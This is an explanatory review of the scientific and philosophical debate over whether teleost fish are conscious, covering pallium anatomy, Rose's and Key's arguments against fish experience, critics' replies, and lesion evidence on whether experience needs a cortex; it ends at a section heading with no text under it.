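# Are teleost fish conscious? The evidence from the pallium and from flexible behaviour

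## What is the question, and what does a fish brain look like?

Teleosts are the group of bony fish that includes almost all living ray-finned species, among them goldfish, zebrafish, trout and cichlids. Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether these animals are conscious. Those who deny it usually point to the pallium, the upper part of the front of the brain, which in mammals forms the neocortex and several other structures. In *Consciousness in teleosts*, the neuroscientist Michael Woodruff (2017) summarises their argument that the fish pallium has too few distinct parts, that its neurons lack the necessary arrangement and internal connections, and that it lacks two-way links with the thalamus, which relays most senses to the neocortex in mammals. They also argue that fish behave too inflexibly to be conscious. Woodruff rejects both the anatomical and the behavioural claims.

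### Experience, access and pain

The dispute is about phenomenal consciousness, which means having any experience at all, so that there is something it is like to be the animal. Access consciousness means that information is available for reasoning, report and the control of action, whether or not the animal feels anything. The philosopher Ned Block distinguished the two in 1995. *Of cortex and consciousness* (Husband 2017) applies his terms to fish and gives the experience of smelling a rose as an example of phenomenal consciousness. Being able to say that there is a rose nearby, or to go and look for it, is access. A fish that follows a scent to food can clearly use the information, but this doesn't show whether it experiences the smell.

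Many authors prefer the word "sentience", which has two meanings. *Animal sentience* (Browning and Birch, 2022) distinguishes a broad sense, the capacity for any subjective experience, from a narrow one, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Woodruff uses the word for phenomenal consciousness, and so does this report, except where an author means only the narrow sense. *The fish in the creek is sentient* (Woodruff, 2018) credits fish only with felt sensations and a point of view from which they perceive their surroundings, not with language or self-awareness. Woodruff compares this with what the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman called primary consciousness. An animal with primary consciousness can remember, and can at best plan for the scene in front of it, but cannot tell itself a story about its life.

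The zoologist James Rose, the best-known early critic of fish consciousness, also uses the term "primary consciousness". In *The Neurobehavioral Nature of Fishes and the Question of Awareness and Pain*, Rose (2002) defines it as moment-to-moment awareness of sensations and some internal states, and denies that fish have even that. So the two sides are largely arguing about the same thing, but they differ over what would count as a sign of it. Rose borrows signs from clinical neurology: sustained and appropriate awareness of the surroundings, obeying a command to do something new, and communicating in a way that shows awareness of the exchange. Doctors need such signs to assess patients, but the signs are less useful for comparing species, because a fish could hardly obey a command even if it were conscious.

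Nociception is the nervous system's detection and processing of harmful stimuli, while pain is a feeling. Key (2014), in *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness*, illustrates the difference with people who have a complete spinal cord injury and no sensation in their legs. When a harmful stimulus is applied to the sole of the foot, the spinal cord still makes the hip and knee bend and the leg pull away, without the brain's involvement.

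The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) draws the same distinction in its current definition of pain as an "unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" linked to actual or potential tissue damage, or resembling one that is. Its notes add that nobody can infer pain from activity in sensory neurons alone, and that an animal's inability to communicate does not rule pain out. Key defines nociception as processing "in the absence of conscious feeling". The IASP definition of nociception, reproduced in UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain*, is more neutral because it covers the encoding of harmful stimuli whether or not pain accompanies it. The neutral sense is better here because it does not settle by definition what a fish feels.

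Research on fish consciousness has concentrated on pain, as Browning and Birch note, but pain is only one kind of experience. A fish that felt no pain might still experience colours or the taste of its food.

### Which animals are meant

Woodruff concedes that, of the roughly 30,000 species of ray-finned fish, biologists have systematically studied the behaviour of only a small percentage in the wild, have run controlled laboratory experiments on fewer, and have examined the brains of very few. Key, who takes the opposing view, also admits to extrapolating from a few species to the rest. Teleosts comprise around 40 orders, but most of the pain experiments that Browning and Birch review used rainbow trout or zebrafish.

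Researchers can sometimes check a generalisation directly. Goldfish, for instance, show trace conditioning, the ability to learn to connect a signal with an event that follows after a gap. Later experiments found the same ability in cod and halibut, which live very differently from goldfish. Woodruff relies on checks like this and defends the conclusions at least for the species the evidence covers.

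"Fish" in the everyday sense is not one natural group. Lampreys and hagfish, which have no jaws, and sharks and rays, which have skeletons of cartilage, are only distant relatives of the teleosts. The family tree in *Non-thalamic origin of zebrafish sensory nuclei implies convergent evolution of visual pathways* (Bloch, Hagio and colleagues, 2020) divides bony fish into two lineages. The ray-finned lineage includes goldfish, while the lobe-finned lineage includes lungfish, coelacanths and every land vertebrate. A lungfish is therefore more closely related to a human than to a goldfish.

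Woodruff leaves out sharks and lobe-finned fish. The text mistakenly labels lobe-finned fish "chondrichthyes", the name for cartilaginous fish. There is a good anatomical reason for the restriction. According to *A detailed 3D MRI brain atlas of the African lungfish Protopterus annectens*, the front of a lungfish's brain develops much as it does in land animals and looks very like an amphibian's, so we can learn little about it from findings on the goldfish pallium.

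### The brain from back to front

All vertebrate brains have a hindbrain, a midbrain and a forebrain. In a teleost they lie roughly in a line, so they are easiest to describe in order from the spinal cord towards the nose.

The hindbrain joins the spinal cord and is part of the lower brainstem, which controls breathing in all vertebrates. The lower brainstem also contains the Mauthner cells, a single pair of easily recognised neurons that *Fish sentience* (Burgos, 2017) singles out as a much-studied basis of the escape reflex. In this reflex, a startled goldfish or zebrafish snaps its body into a C shape and darts away.

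The optic tectum is in the midbrain, above and in front of the hindbrain. This layered structure receives input from the eyes and every other sense a teleost has except smell, including the lateral line, a system along the body that detects movement in the water, and, in a few species, a sense for electric fields. The tectum holds topographic maps, in which neighbouring neurons represent neighbouring points in space, and uses them to direct movement. These maps are egocentric, meaning that they represent where things are relative to the fish. The mammalian counterpart of the tectum is the superior colliculus. Fish have no visual cortex, and *Hypothalamic Projections to the Optic Tectum in Larval Zebrafish* reports the hypothesis that their proportionally larger tectum does some of the visual processing that the cortex does in mammals.

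The thalamus is part of the forebrain. In mammals it is the main gateway to the neocortex. In teleosts it is less prominent, although part of it responds to sights and sounds and sends fibres to the pallium. Most sensory signals instead reach the pallium through the preglomerular complex, a group of cell clusters nearby. Bloch and colleagues list vision, hearing, the lateral line, taste and possibly touch among its inputs. Signals from the eye, for example, travel to the tectum, then to the lateral part of the complex, then to the pallium. One of the main disputes is whether the complex is comparable to the mammalian thalamus.

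The telencephalon is at the front of the brain. The olfactory bulbs, at its forward end, receive signals from the nose. The lower part of the telencephalon is the subpallium, which contains the striatum, and the upper part is the pallium. Anatomists agree that these two parts correspond to the subpallium and pallium of other vertebrates, but they dispute almost all the finer correspondences.

### Eversion

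Much of the disagreement comes from the way the fish telencephalon grows. In every vertebrate, the telencephalon begins as the front end of a tube. In mammals and most other vertebrates, the walls of the tube balloon out into two hollow hemispheres, each around a fluid-filled space called a ventricle. This process is called evagination. An adult ray-finned fish instead has two solid lobes, with a T-shaped ventricle that runs down between them and spreads over the top, under a thin membrane. Tissue that lines an inner cavity in a mammal therefore faces upwards in a fish, as a result of a process called eversion.

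The traditional explanation is that the side walls of the tube fold outwards and over, like a book falling open. This would reverse the order of the parts, so tissue near the midline in a fish would match tissue on the outer side in a mammal, and vice versa (Lal and Kawakami, 2022, *Integrated Behavioral, Genetic and Brain Circuit Visualization Methods to Unravel Functional Anatomy*).

Anatomists had inferred this mostly from the brains of larval and adult fish. Folgueira, Bayley and colleagues (2012), in *Morphogenesis underlying the development of the everted teleost telencephalon*, watched it happen in living zebrafish embryos and found a different sequence:

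1. At 15 to 16 hours after fertilisation the future forebrain is a solid rod of cells. The ventricles begin to open at about 18 hours, starting in the hindbrain and reaching the forebrain last.
2. Between about 18 and 22 hours a deep groove opens between the telencephalon and the part of the forebrain behind it. The groove gives the telencephalon a rear wall that faces the ventricle, and it pushes the rearmost pallial tissue out to the side.
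3. From the second to the fifth day the pallium grows rapidly, mainly from front to back. Its rear wall bulges up against the roof of the groove, so that some of the ventricle's lining now lies on the upper surface. The roof stretches forward over the lobes and becomes the thin membrane that covers them.

To test the traditional account, the team marked small groups of cells by turning a fluorescent protein in them from green to red, then looked for their descendants two or three days later. Outward folding should have carried the marked cells sideways. Instead, cells near the midline stayed there, as did those further out, and both groups spread into long columns running from front to back. This is strong evidence against simple outward folding in the first five days, though Folgueira and colleagues allow that more folding may occur later.

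The older description still appears in recent literature, including the 2026 review *Molecular Control of Neural Stem Cell Quiescence in the Adult Zebrafish Telencephalon*. *Spatially resolved cell atlas of the teleost telencephalon and deep homology*, a 2024 study of cichlids, supports a "partial eversion" model, in which different portions of the medial pallium correspond to different parts of the pallium in other vertebrates. This matters for the question of consciousness because position is a poor guide to which structures correspond, so failing to find a counterpart of the neocortex where a mammal would have it does not show that the fish lacks one.

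### The five divisions of the pallium

Anatomists label each division of the teleost pallium with a D, for "dorsal telencephalon", and a second letter for its position. The connections in the table, except those of Dp, follow Woodruff's summary.

| Division | Position in each lobe | Main connections |
|---|---|---|
| Dm (medial) | Beside the midline | Hearing, taste and lateral line, through the preglomerular complex |
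| Dl (lateral) | Outer side | Much of the visual input, by the same route |
| Dd (dorsal) | On top, between Dm and Dl | Two-way links with Dm and Dl |
| Dc (central) | The core | Two-way links with other divisions; main output to the tectum and preglomerular complex |
| Dp (posterior) | Towards the rear | Smell, from the olfactory bulbs |

Further letters and numbers mark smaller parts. Dld and Dlv are the upper and lower portions of Dl. In *Sensory maps in the telencephalic pallium of goldfish*, Ocaña, Gómez and colleagues (2026) number the parts of the goldfish's Dm from Dm1 at the front to Dm4 at the back. They report broad agreement that teleosts have counterparts of the mammalian hippocampus, olfactory cortex and pallial amygdala. Whether teleosts also have a counterpart of the neocortex remains highly controversial.

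### The mammalian neocortex

The neocortex, which only mammals have, is the folded sheet that makes up most of the surface of a human brain. Its neurons lie in six layers, which differ in their cell types and in where their fibres go. Neurons stacked through the layers form a column and tend to respond to the same thing, such as a touch on one patch of skin. Columns are discrete in the part of the cortex that handles touch, but elsewhere, as in the visual cortex of some mammals, they can overlap and blend into each other.

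The sheet also divides into areas with different functions. Vision, hearing and touch have separate areas, each with input from its own part of the thalamus. These sensory areas contain topographic maps, in which neighbouring points on the skin, or neighbouring sound frequencies, activate neighbouring points in the cortex. The cortex sends fibres back to the thalamus, and its areas are densely connected to one another. Most of the human neocortex consists of association areas, which specialise in neither sensation nor movement.

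Rose ties consciousness to this whole arrangement rather than to any one layer or map. Rose interprets the human evidence as showing that activity confined to the sensory areas is not enough. On this view, consciousness depends on exceptionally dense connections within the neocortex and between it and the thalamus, and on enough tissue for different regions to do different things at the same time. Key later took a similar approach and listed structural requirements for consciousness. The disagreement about fish is over whether experience needs these particular structures, and whether the fish pallium has something that performs the same function.

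### The dispute since 2002

Rose's 2002 review appeared in a fisheries journal when critics were attacking commercial and sport fishing as inhumane. Rose argued that reactions to harmful stimuli are separate from the experience of pain, that awareness of pain in humans depends on specific regions of the cerebral cortex, and that fish have neither those regions nor any functional equivalent. Rose concluded that fish cannot feel pain or fear, but did not dismiss their welfare, accepting that they have strong, unconscious stress responses that people should avoid provoking.

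Key's first article came out online in December 2014, though other authors usually cite it as 2015. In it, Key examined six reasons for believing that fish feel pain, from escape behaviour to the response to painkillers, and argued that circuits below the telencephalon explain the behaviour better. Key accepted that both birds and mammals have the neural architecture for experience.

A second article, *Why fish do not feel pain* (Key, 2016), started from the human brain instead. It identified the region Key considers directly responsible for feeling pain, then looked for that region's main structural features in fish. The journal *Animal Sentience* published it with open commentary, which drew 43 pieces by other authors and three replies by Key. The neuroanatomist Georg Striedter objected that the lack of a neocortex does not imply an inability to feel pain, while the psychologist Stuart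 Derbyshire agreed with Key. In one reply, Key acknowledged that the commentaries were on balance against his view, but answered that popular opinion does not decide scientific questions.

Woodruff's *Consciousness in teleosts* followed in the same journal in 2017 and drew 15 commentaries. It widened the subject from pain to experience in general and focused mostly on the anatomy of the pallium. Some commentators doubted the method more than the facts. Jay Stauffer argued that similar anatomy does not imply comparable function, and Yoram Gutfreund argued that neuroscience has no answers about animal consciousness at all. Woodruff's reply, *Sentience in fishes* (2018), clarified that the argument requires only that the pallium work in ways relevantly similar to the neocortex. The two need not be homologous (correspond through common descent).

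When both sides wrote, there was little direct evidence of how the senses are laid out across the pallium. In July 2026, Ocaña and colleagues reported what they call the first direct evidence of topographic sensory maps in the teleost pallium. They stained the exposed pallium of living goldfish with a dye whose fluorescence changes with the voltage across neurons' membranes, and filmed its upper surface while they touched the fish, played sounds, delivered tastes and showed lights. Each kind of stimulus activated its own area, though the areas for touch and sound partly overlapped.

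## Why do some scientists say that fish cannot have experiences?

Rose and Key accept that fish detect injury, flee from danger and learn to avoid it, but deny that fish feel anything as they do so. Both begin their arguments with humans, the only animals that can report their experiences. They disagree about which brain structures human experience depends on, and so about which other animals might be conscious.

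### Rose's argument from the human brain

Rose's main claims are that behaviour is different from experience, that human awareness depends on the cerebral cortex, and that fish have no cortex of the relevant kind.

Rose argues that a body can react to harm without any experience of pain. During surgery, a dose of anaesthetic that removes awareness of pain does not always stop the patient's body from reacting to the knife, which is one reason why anaesthetists also give drugs that paralyse the muscles. Even single-celled organisms, which have no nervous system, react to harmful stimuli. Rose also argues that learning does not require awareness. People can learn associations without it, and so can animals that have no brain, so a fish that learns to avoid an electric shock may not feel the shock.

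Rose accepts that fish behaviour is complex. Courtship, feeding and escape depend on motor programs in the brainstem and spinal cord that are far more complex than reflexes. Rose (2016), in *Pain in fish*, criticises Key for describing unconscious behaviour as "reflexive", because people also do many complicated things unconsciously. Evidence of complex behaviour therefore does not answer Rose's argument. Critics would have to show that fish do the kinds of things that humans cannot do without awareness.

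The animal welfare scientist Donald Broom rejects the distinction between nociception and pain. In *Fish brains and behaviour indicate capacity for feeling pain* (2016), he calls it a relic of attempts to separate humans from other animals, and argues that behaviour is the best evidence of pain even in humans. The surgical cases are a good reason to keep the distinction, because they show that some reactions can happen without pain. But they don't rule out behaviour as evidence of pain.

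Rose's evidence for the role of the cortex comes largely from brain imaging and patients with brain damage. The brainstem and thalamus keep the cortex in working order, but Rose holds that they cannot produce awareness alone. For example, people are unaware of what their cerebellum and hypothalamus are doing, even though these control posture and heart rate. Rose compares consciousness to a computer monitor that displays only some of the programs that are running. A fish would be like a computer that runs its programs with the monitor off.

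This comparison assumes that only a neocortex can serve as the monitor. Rose finds it highly implausible that animals without a neocortex produce consciousness in some other way. Vertebrates tend to solve shared problems with shared structures, and a new ability usually comes with a conspicuous new structure. Bats that navigate by echo, for instance, have areas of auditory cortex that other mammals lack. A separate mechanism for consciousness in fish should therefore be noticeable, and Rose thinks anatomists understand fish brains well enough to rule one out. The most striking specialisations of fish brains are in the brainstem. A goldfish has a large lobe for taste in its hindbrain, but the taste pathway gets smaller as it approaches the front of the brain. Rose thinks consciousness needs a great deal of densely connected tissue, and so compares expecting it from a fish brain to expecting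 a desktop computer from 1982 to run modern software.

The evolutionary part of the argument depends on when experience evolved. If it evolved with the neocortex, Rose is right to look for a new structure. But Broom thinks all vertebrates need some capacity for pain in order to survive, which would make pain very old. Following Rose's principle would then mean looking for its basis in the parts of the brain that fish and mammals share.

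Rose's conclusion also varies in strength. In some passages Rose concludes that fish experience none of their brain activity, and in others only that they lack a "human-like awareness of pain, suffering or distress", which is a much weaker claim. Rose applies similar reasoning to mammals. Association cortex, which Rose considers most important for consciousness, makes up only a small part of the neocortex in most mammals, so Rose thinks it extremely improbable that these mammals have experiences like ours. But a rat or a fish could still have experiences very unlike ours. By 2016 Rose was inclined to agree with the biologist Marian Dawkins that nobody is likely to settle the question of animal consciousness soon.

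### Key's argument, step by step

Key argues that to have experiences, an animal needs a brain with certain structural features, but not necessarily a neocortex. It does not matter where these features are or what anatomists call them. The main steps of Key's 2015 and 2016 articles are as follows.

| Step | Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | Animals can react to harm, and learn to avoid it, without feeling anything, so this behaviour does not show that fish feel pain. | About behaviour |
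| Premise 2 | In humans, feeling pain depends on processing in the cortex. | About mammals |
| Premise 3 | The cortex can do this processing because of particular features of its structure. | About mammals |
| Premise 4 | No vertebrate can have experiences unless its brain has these features, or parts that do the same work. | Bridge from structure to experience |
| Premise 5 | The fish pallium lacks these features, and no other part of a fish's brain has all of them. | About fish |
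| Conclusion | Fish do not feel pain or have any other experience. | Follows from premises 4 and 5 |

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject either the claim about fish anatomy or the premise that links brain structure to experience. Researchers can test the anatomical claim by examining fish. But they have no independent way to find out which vertebrates have experiences, so they can only ask how well the evidence from humans and other mammals supports the linking premise.

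Several commentators took Key to be arguing that an animal must have a human cortex to feel pain. In his reply, *Going beyond just-so stories*, Key (2016) denies this. He says that an animal that lacks any one of the features he lists cannot have experiences, but that an animal with all of them might still feel nothing.

### The five requirements

Key takes all five requirements from the mammalian cortex. The first is that different senses have separate regions. Humans have an estimated 200 cortical areas, and vision alone uses more than a dozen at the same time. Key suggests that this separation helps make sensations feel different. For example, the places activated by heat and pinpricks are more clearly separated in the insula, a fold of cortex involved in pain, than in the main area for touch.

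The second requirement is topographic maps, in which neurons that respond to different parts of a stimulus sit in different places. This arrangement allows fine discrimination. Changing the size of a map changes how sensitive the animal is to the part of the stimulus that the map represents.

Key's third requirement is layers, which keep different inputs apart. Most fibres from the thalamus end in the fourth layer of the cortex, while fibres from other cortical areas end in the first three. Layers also make the brain easier to wire. If neurons of one type lie together, a few chemical signals can guide a growing fibre to them. In a random mixture, the fibre would have to find its target by trial and error. Key cites mice in which researchers disrupted the layers by deleting the Pax6 gene from the cortex. These mice had neurological problems similar to those of people with only one working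 copy of the gene.

The fourth requirement is columns, or the smaller minicolumns within them. In the part of a primate's cortex that handles touch, a column is about 0.4 millimetres wide. A minicolumn contains 80 to 100 neurons. Signals pass from its middle layer to the upper layers and then down to the fifth, which soon sends a signal back to the upper layers. Key thinks the resulting bursts of activity help a signal stand out from background noise. In one experiment, monkeys did better on difficult trials when researchers stimulated neurons in the fifth layer with a pattern of activity recorded during successful trials.

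Finally, Key requires strong connections between neighbouring minicolumns and between distant regions. Without them, the separate processing of colour, shape and position would not combine into one experience. Signals have to travel in both directions, so that later stages of processing can influence earlier ones. Several theories link this re-entrant processing to consciousness. Key cites experiments in which magnetic pulses disrupted both the signals returning to the first visual area of the human cortex and people's awareness of what was in front of them.

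The evidence is stronger for some of the five requirements than for others. The experiments on returning signals bear directly on awareness, because human subjects could report what they saw. The experiments on layers and columns show that these help a mammal's cortex to develop and work properly, but they don't show that experience depends on them, since a brain could need layers only to process information efficiently.

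### What Key says fish lack

Key accepts that one division of the fish pallium, Dd, may be homologous to the neocortex. But the pallium has no layers, and Key interprets recordings and anatomical tracing as showing that visual signals spread diffusely across it instead of going to several connected, mapped areas. Key also finds no evidence of repeated small circuits like minicolumns. Key argues that such a pallium could not separate the senses sharply enough for each to have a distinct feeling.

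Some of these claims have stronger support than others. Diffuse visual signals would be positive evidence against maps, at least for vision, but a lack of evidence for small circuits might only mean that few people had looked for them. The goldfish recordings published in 2026 have since cast doubt on the claim that fish lack sensory regions and maps.

Key also considers whether another part of the brain could take over. The midbrain and hindbrain of some fish have separate sensory processing, layers and column-like modules, so they come close to meeting four of the five requirements. Key excludes them because they lack the connections needed to bind information together. Key also argues that the optic tectum cannot be responsible for pain because fish still startle after losing it, which means they don't need it to respond to touch. This argument is hard to reconcile with Key's first premise.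 If a startle response is not evidence of feeling, we cannot use the fact that fish startle without a tectum to judge whether the tectum was involved in feeling. The case against the tectum therefore depends mainly on its lack of the necessary connections.

### Why birds pass the test

Key's 2015 article applies the requirements to animals that have the five features "or their functionally analogous counterparts". A counterpart is a structure that looks different but has the same function. Key needs this phrase because birds have no neocortex, and much of their pallium consists of clusters of neurons instead of layered sheets.

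Key argues that birds meet the requirements anyway. Some clusters in a bird's pallium behave like individual layers of the neocortex, and column-like units run across them. Birds also have separate regions, topographic maps and strong connections. Key's reply to commentators adds evidence from hearing. When a monkey or mouse makes a sound, its motor cortex sends a signal that reduces activity in its auditory cortex, which helps it tell its own voice from other sounds. Songbirds have a similar connection between the corresponding parts of the pallium, and use it in learning to sing. Key points out that this does not show whether songbirds are conscious of their songs.

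Balcombe (2016), in *Cognitive evidence of fish sentience*, objects that if lacking a cortex rules out pain in fish, it must also rule out pain in birds. This is unfair to Key, who asks for the features of a cortex or their equivalents. Sneddon and Leach (2016), in *Anthropomorphic denial of fish pain*, make the better objection that Key acknowledges how different a bird's brain is from a human's without denying that birds feel pain. They also argue that Key counts some kinds of evidence in favour of pain in mammals but discounts the same kinds in fish.

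Key can partly answer each objection. Studies had found likely counterparts of cortical layers and columns in birds, but Key knew of none in the fish pallium. Rats that have lost the cerebrum cannot learn to avoid an electric shock, whereas many fish without a telencephalon can, though more slowly. Key argues from this difference that avoidance is weaker evidence of experience in fish than in mammals.

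But if clusters of neurons can serve the same function as layers in a bird, the absence of visible layers in a fish is not evidence against fish consciousness. Researchers would have to find out whether other parts of the fish pallium serve that function, and that possibility is much harder to rule out. Key's position on birds is also not fully settled. The 2015 article concludes that birds appear to have the necessary machinery for consciousness, but the reply says that they appear to have only "some of these prerequisite neural properties", which would not be enough if every property is necessary.

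### Does the same function need the same structure?

Key links brain structure to experience through what he calls the bioengineering principle that "structure determines function". He gives examples that hold from fish to humans. Smell depends on small clusters of connections in the olfactory bulbs, turning towards something the animal sees depends on the layered tectum, and locomotion depends on rhythm-generating circuits in the spinal cord.

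Taken literally, the principle means that similar structures have similar functions. To conclude that fish cannot have experiences, Key needs the converse, that the same function always requires a similar structure. The examples support the converse for smell, orienting and locomotion, but they do not show that it is true of every function. Manzotti (2016), in *No evidence that pain is painful neural process*, objects that a structure may be necessary for pain in mammals without being necessary in every organism. Dinets (2016), in *No cortex, no cry*, gives learning and attention as counterexamples. The cortex is essential for both in mammals, so by the same reasoning fish should be incapable of either, yet they can do both.

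Striedter raised a similar problem about movement, pointing out that fish can swim without a telencephalon, but damage to the motor cortex paralyses primates. Key replied that fish and mammals have much the same rhythm-generating circuits in the brainstem and spinal cord. Even a cat or dog whose spinal cord is cut off from its brain can make walking movements if a harness supports its weight. Key therefore took the example to confirm that the same function depends on the same structure.

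This is a good answer about movement, but it also shows how evidence from injured people can mislead. Someone who knew only that damage to the motor cortex paralyses humans might conclude that an animal without one could not move. Biologists avoid this mistake because they know which circuits produce the movement, but they lack the same knowledge about experience.

Key responds to his critics by asking them for a mechanism. One commentator compared the cortex and the fish brain to a jet engine and a propeller, which both make an aeroplane fly. Key asks what the "propeller" in the brainstem is, where it is, and how it does the same job. He says that critics who cannot answer are treating the brainstem as a "black box". Rose also complains that nobody has proposed a plausible alternative mechanism. It is reasonable to ask for one, and the lack of a good candidate makes consciousness in fish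 less likely than it would otherwise be. But nobody can yet explain why activity in the cortex feels like anything either, so it is unclear what an alternative mechanism would have to reproduce.

### Key's later theory

In later work Key replaces the list of anatomical features with a requirement about computation. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, which applies this approach to insects, traces it to a 2018 paper by Key and Brown. *A First Principles Approach to Subjective Experience* (2022) sets it out for animals in general. The central idea is the forward model, a circuit that predicts the output of a neural process from its inputs. It might, for example, predict the sound of an animal's own call from the command to make it. The circuit needs parts that make the prediction, detect any error and feed back a correction. Key and colleagues argue that an animal cannot have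 subjective experiences without a hierarchy of forward models. As before, they regard the structure as necessary but not sufficient.

Key and colleagues also use the theory to give a fuller answer to the objection that different structures might do the same job. Their analogy is addition. A person can add 23 and 56 by adding the tens and then the units, or by working digit by digit, but both methods have to combine two numbers to produce a third. Similarly, they argue, brains may produce experience with different arrangements of neurons and still share a minimal structure, if we describe that structure abstractly enough.

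The minimal requirement includes neither layers nor columns, so a fish pallium that lacked both could still qualify if it contained the right hierarchy of predicting circuits. Key and colleagues say that their approach removes the need to rely on behaviour or on homologies between brains. But it still needs an argument linking these circuits to experience, because someone could accept that a brain contains stacked forward models, or that it lacks them, and ask what this has to do with feeling. They say in the 2022 paper that no neuroscientific theory has yet revealed the computations that generate subjective experience.

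### Derbyshire's argument from explicit knowledge

In *Fish lack the brains and the psychology for pain*, Derbyshire (2016) agrees with Key's conclusion but puts less weight on anatomy, arguing that the debate must address what pain is. Circuits below the cortex might give a fish an immediate, raw kind of "pain". The cortex becomes obviously necessary only if pain is a "state of explicit knowing", in which the subject knows that it is in pain. Derbyshire says that attributing pain to fish seems absurd only in this second sense.

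Derbyshire's argument would still hold if researchers found maps, layers or columns in the fish pallium, since none of them would show that a fish knows what it feels. Its weakness is its definition of pain. If a raw sensation already feels like something, a fish that had one would be phenomenally conscious, even if it did not know that it was in pain. The argument would then rule out only a more sophisticated kind of pain, and fish might still have experiences.

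To rule out raw experience as well, Derbyshire would need to show that a subject feels only what it is aware of feeling. Some philosophers and neuroscientists defend a view of this kind, called higher-order theory. In the philosopher David Rosenthal's version, the brain's first representation of an injury becomes conscious only when the brain also represents itself as being in that state. Key and colleagues are sympathetic to parts of this theory, but they object in *A First Principles Approach to Subjective Experience* that it does not explain why representing a state a second time should make it feel like anything.

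## Does experience need a cerebral cortex?

Rose and Key both base their arguments about fish on the human cortex. Damage to the cortex can take away particular experiences, such as seeing one half of a scene. But excluding fish requires the stronger claim that there is no experience at all without a cortex or something very like it. Studies of patients and other mammals can help test whether any experience survives the loss of the cortex. Studies of birds, which have no neocortex, can help show whether a different structure could serve the same function.

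### Evidence for the cortex

Some of the most direct evidence comes from the transcranial magnetic stimulation experiments that Key cites, several of them by Mika Koivisto and colleagues. A coil against the scalp produces a brief magnetic pulse that disturbs the neurons beneath it. A well-timed pulse can disturb the signals returning to the primary visual cortex, at the back of the head, after the first wave of visual signals has passed. The subjects missed a stimulus but remained conscious. In one experiment, the pulse also made people less accurate when they had to guess, so it may have removed some of the visual information as well as the experience of it.

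Blindsight seems to be a clearer case of using information without experiencing it. People with damage to the primary visual cortex often report seeing nothing in the affected part of their visual field. Yet when pressed to guess, some can point to a light there, or judge which way it is moving, far more accurately than chance. The usual explanation is that signals bypass the damaged area, partly through the superior colliculus, the part of the mammalian midbrain that corresponds to the fish's optic tectum. If so, the midbrain can guide a response to something the person does not experience, and a fish might respond to everything in this way. Sceptics reply that the patients may have faint or odd experiences that they hesitate to call seeing. The patients also still have most of their cortex, so their guesses may not depend on the midbrain alone.

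Damage to the cortex can also stop the midbrain from working properly. *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (Merker, 2007) describes how James Sprague discovered this in cats in the 1960s. Sprague removed the visual areas from one side of the brain, and the cats stopped responding to anything in the opposite half of their visual field. When he then removed the superior colliculus on the undamaged side, the cats began turning towards moving objects in the "blind" half again. Cutting a small bundle of fibres between the two colliculi had the same effect. The first operation had left the colliculus on the damaged side under excessive inhibition, and the second partly released it.

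The cats did not recover the ability to tell patterns apart, and turning towards an object does not prove that a cat sees it. But the experiment shows that a symptom of cortical damage may come partly from a disabled midbrain. This explanation is less helpful for blindsight, where accurate guesses suggest that the midbrain still works.

For pain, Key relies on experiments in which researchers injected dilute formalin, an irritant, into a rat's paw. A rat normally shakes and licks the paw and keeps its weight off it. Rats still reacted after surgeons disconnected the forebrain from the brainstem. Morphine reduced the reactions in rats given a sham operation, which left the connections intact, but not in rats whose forebrain had been disconnected. In other experiments, morphine reduced the reactions when researchers applied it directly to parts of the cortex. Key concludes that rats feel pain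 in the forebrain, and that morphine works by changing what they feel there.

These results show that morphine's ability to reduce the reactions depends on the forebrain, but they do not show where pain is produced. The brainstem can produce the shaking and licking on its own, so morphine in the cortex probably reduces them by changing the signals that the cortex sends down to the brainstem. The cortex could send such signals whether it produces pain or only regulates it. Key maintains that animals can react to harm without feeling pain, which makes the reactions a doubtful measure of it. The operation also disconnects the whole forebrain, including the thalamus and other parts below the cortex, so it cannot isolate the role of the cortex.

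That last point also affects Key's evidence about avoidance. An intact rat begins to escape from cold at about 16°C, whereas brainstem reflexes such as licking a paw appear only below 5°C. Rats without a cerebrum also fail to learn to avoid shocks. Key concludes from these findings that the cerebrum detects a threat before it does any damage, as we would expect if rats feel pain. But removing only the cortex does much less harm. According to Merker, rats without a cortex stand, climb, groom, play, swim and mate, and they can raise young, though an expert can spot abnormalities. In several tests they learn as readily as normal rats. Cats that lose the cortex in infancy find their way about by sight and touch and can solve a visual problem in a maze. So at least some of what rats lose with the cerebrum may depend on structures beneath the cortex.

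Rose would probably say that rats without a cortex run complex motor programs and feel nothing, and their behaviour cannot rule this out. But anyone who treats purposeful, motivated behaviour as a sign of experience in a normal rat needs another reason to deny experience to a rat without a cortex.

### Feelings after damage to the human cortex

In a commentary on Key's 2016 article, the pain researcher Marshall Devor argues that Key's account of the human evidence is misleading. Brain scans show that signals related to pain reach the cortex, but not that the cortex produces the feeling. Removing S1 and S2, the two main areas of cortex for touch, may strengthen or weaken pain but does not abolish it. Electrically stimulating areas associated with pain rarely causes pain, and epileptic seizures almost never begin with it. By contrast, damaging or stimulating the cortex has striking and reliable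 effects on sight, hearing, smell and touch.

This weakens Key's case about pain more than the case about experience in general. If anything, Devor's comparison supports the view that people need the cortex to see and hear. It also leaves other areas as candidates for pain. Key gives the insula an important role and cites work in which researchers stimulated the human insula directly.

But people can have feelings without an insula. In 2013 Antonio Damasio, Hanna Damasio and Daniel Tranel described a man who had lost the insula on both sides of his brain to a viral infection and who still reported pain, pleasure and emotions. In their commentary on Key, Damasio and Damasio conclude that human feelings do not depend "exclusively" on the cortex, which leaves open that feelings might require the cortex along with other structures. The man also kept other areas of cortex that respond to harmful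 stimuli, so his case is evidence against the insula as the seat of feeling, but much weaker evidence against the cortex as a whole.

In the 1950s the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and the neurologist Herbert Jasper had suggested that a central system in the upper brainstem carries out the final stage of integration, though they thought it normally works through the cortex and not by itself. They treated epilepsy by removing large pieces of cortex under local anaesthetic, while the patients stayed awake and talked to them. Their 1954 book drew on 750 operations. According to Merker, removing the tissue never interrupted a patient's consciousness. Even patients who lost an entire hemisphere remained conscious, though they lost certain abilities and kinds of information.

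Each of these patients kept a good deal of cortex, so the operations cannot show that a person could be conscious with none. Massive damage to both hemispheres in an adult usually leads to a vegetative state, in which the patient is sometimes awake but shows no sign of awareness. Merker answers that such damage also disrupts the brainstem by removing its normal input from the cortex, much as happened in Sprague's cats. If he is right, adult patients cannot show whether consciousness requires a cortex, because an adult who loses the cortex also loses normal brainstem function.

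### Children born with almost no cortex

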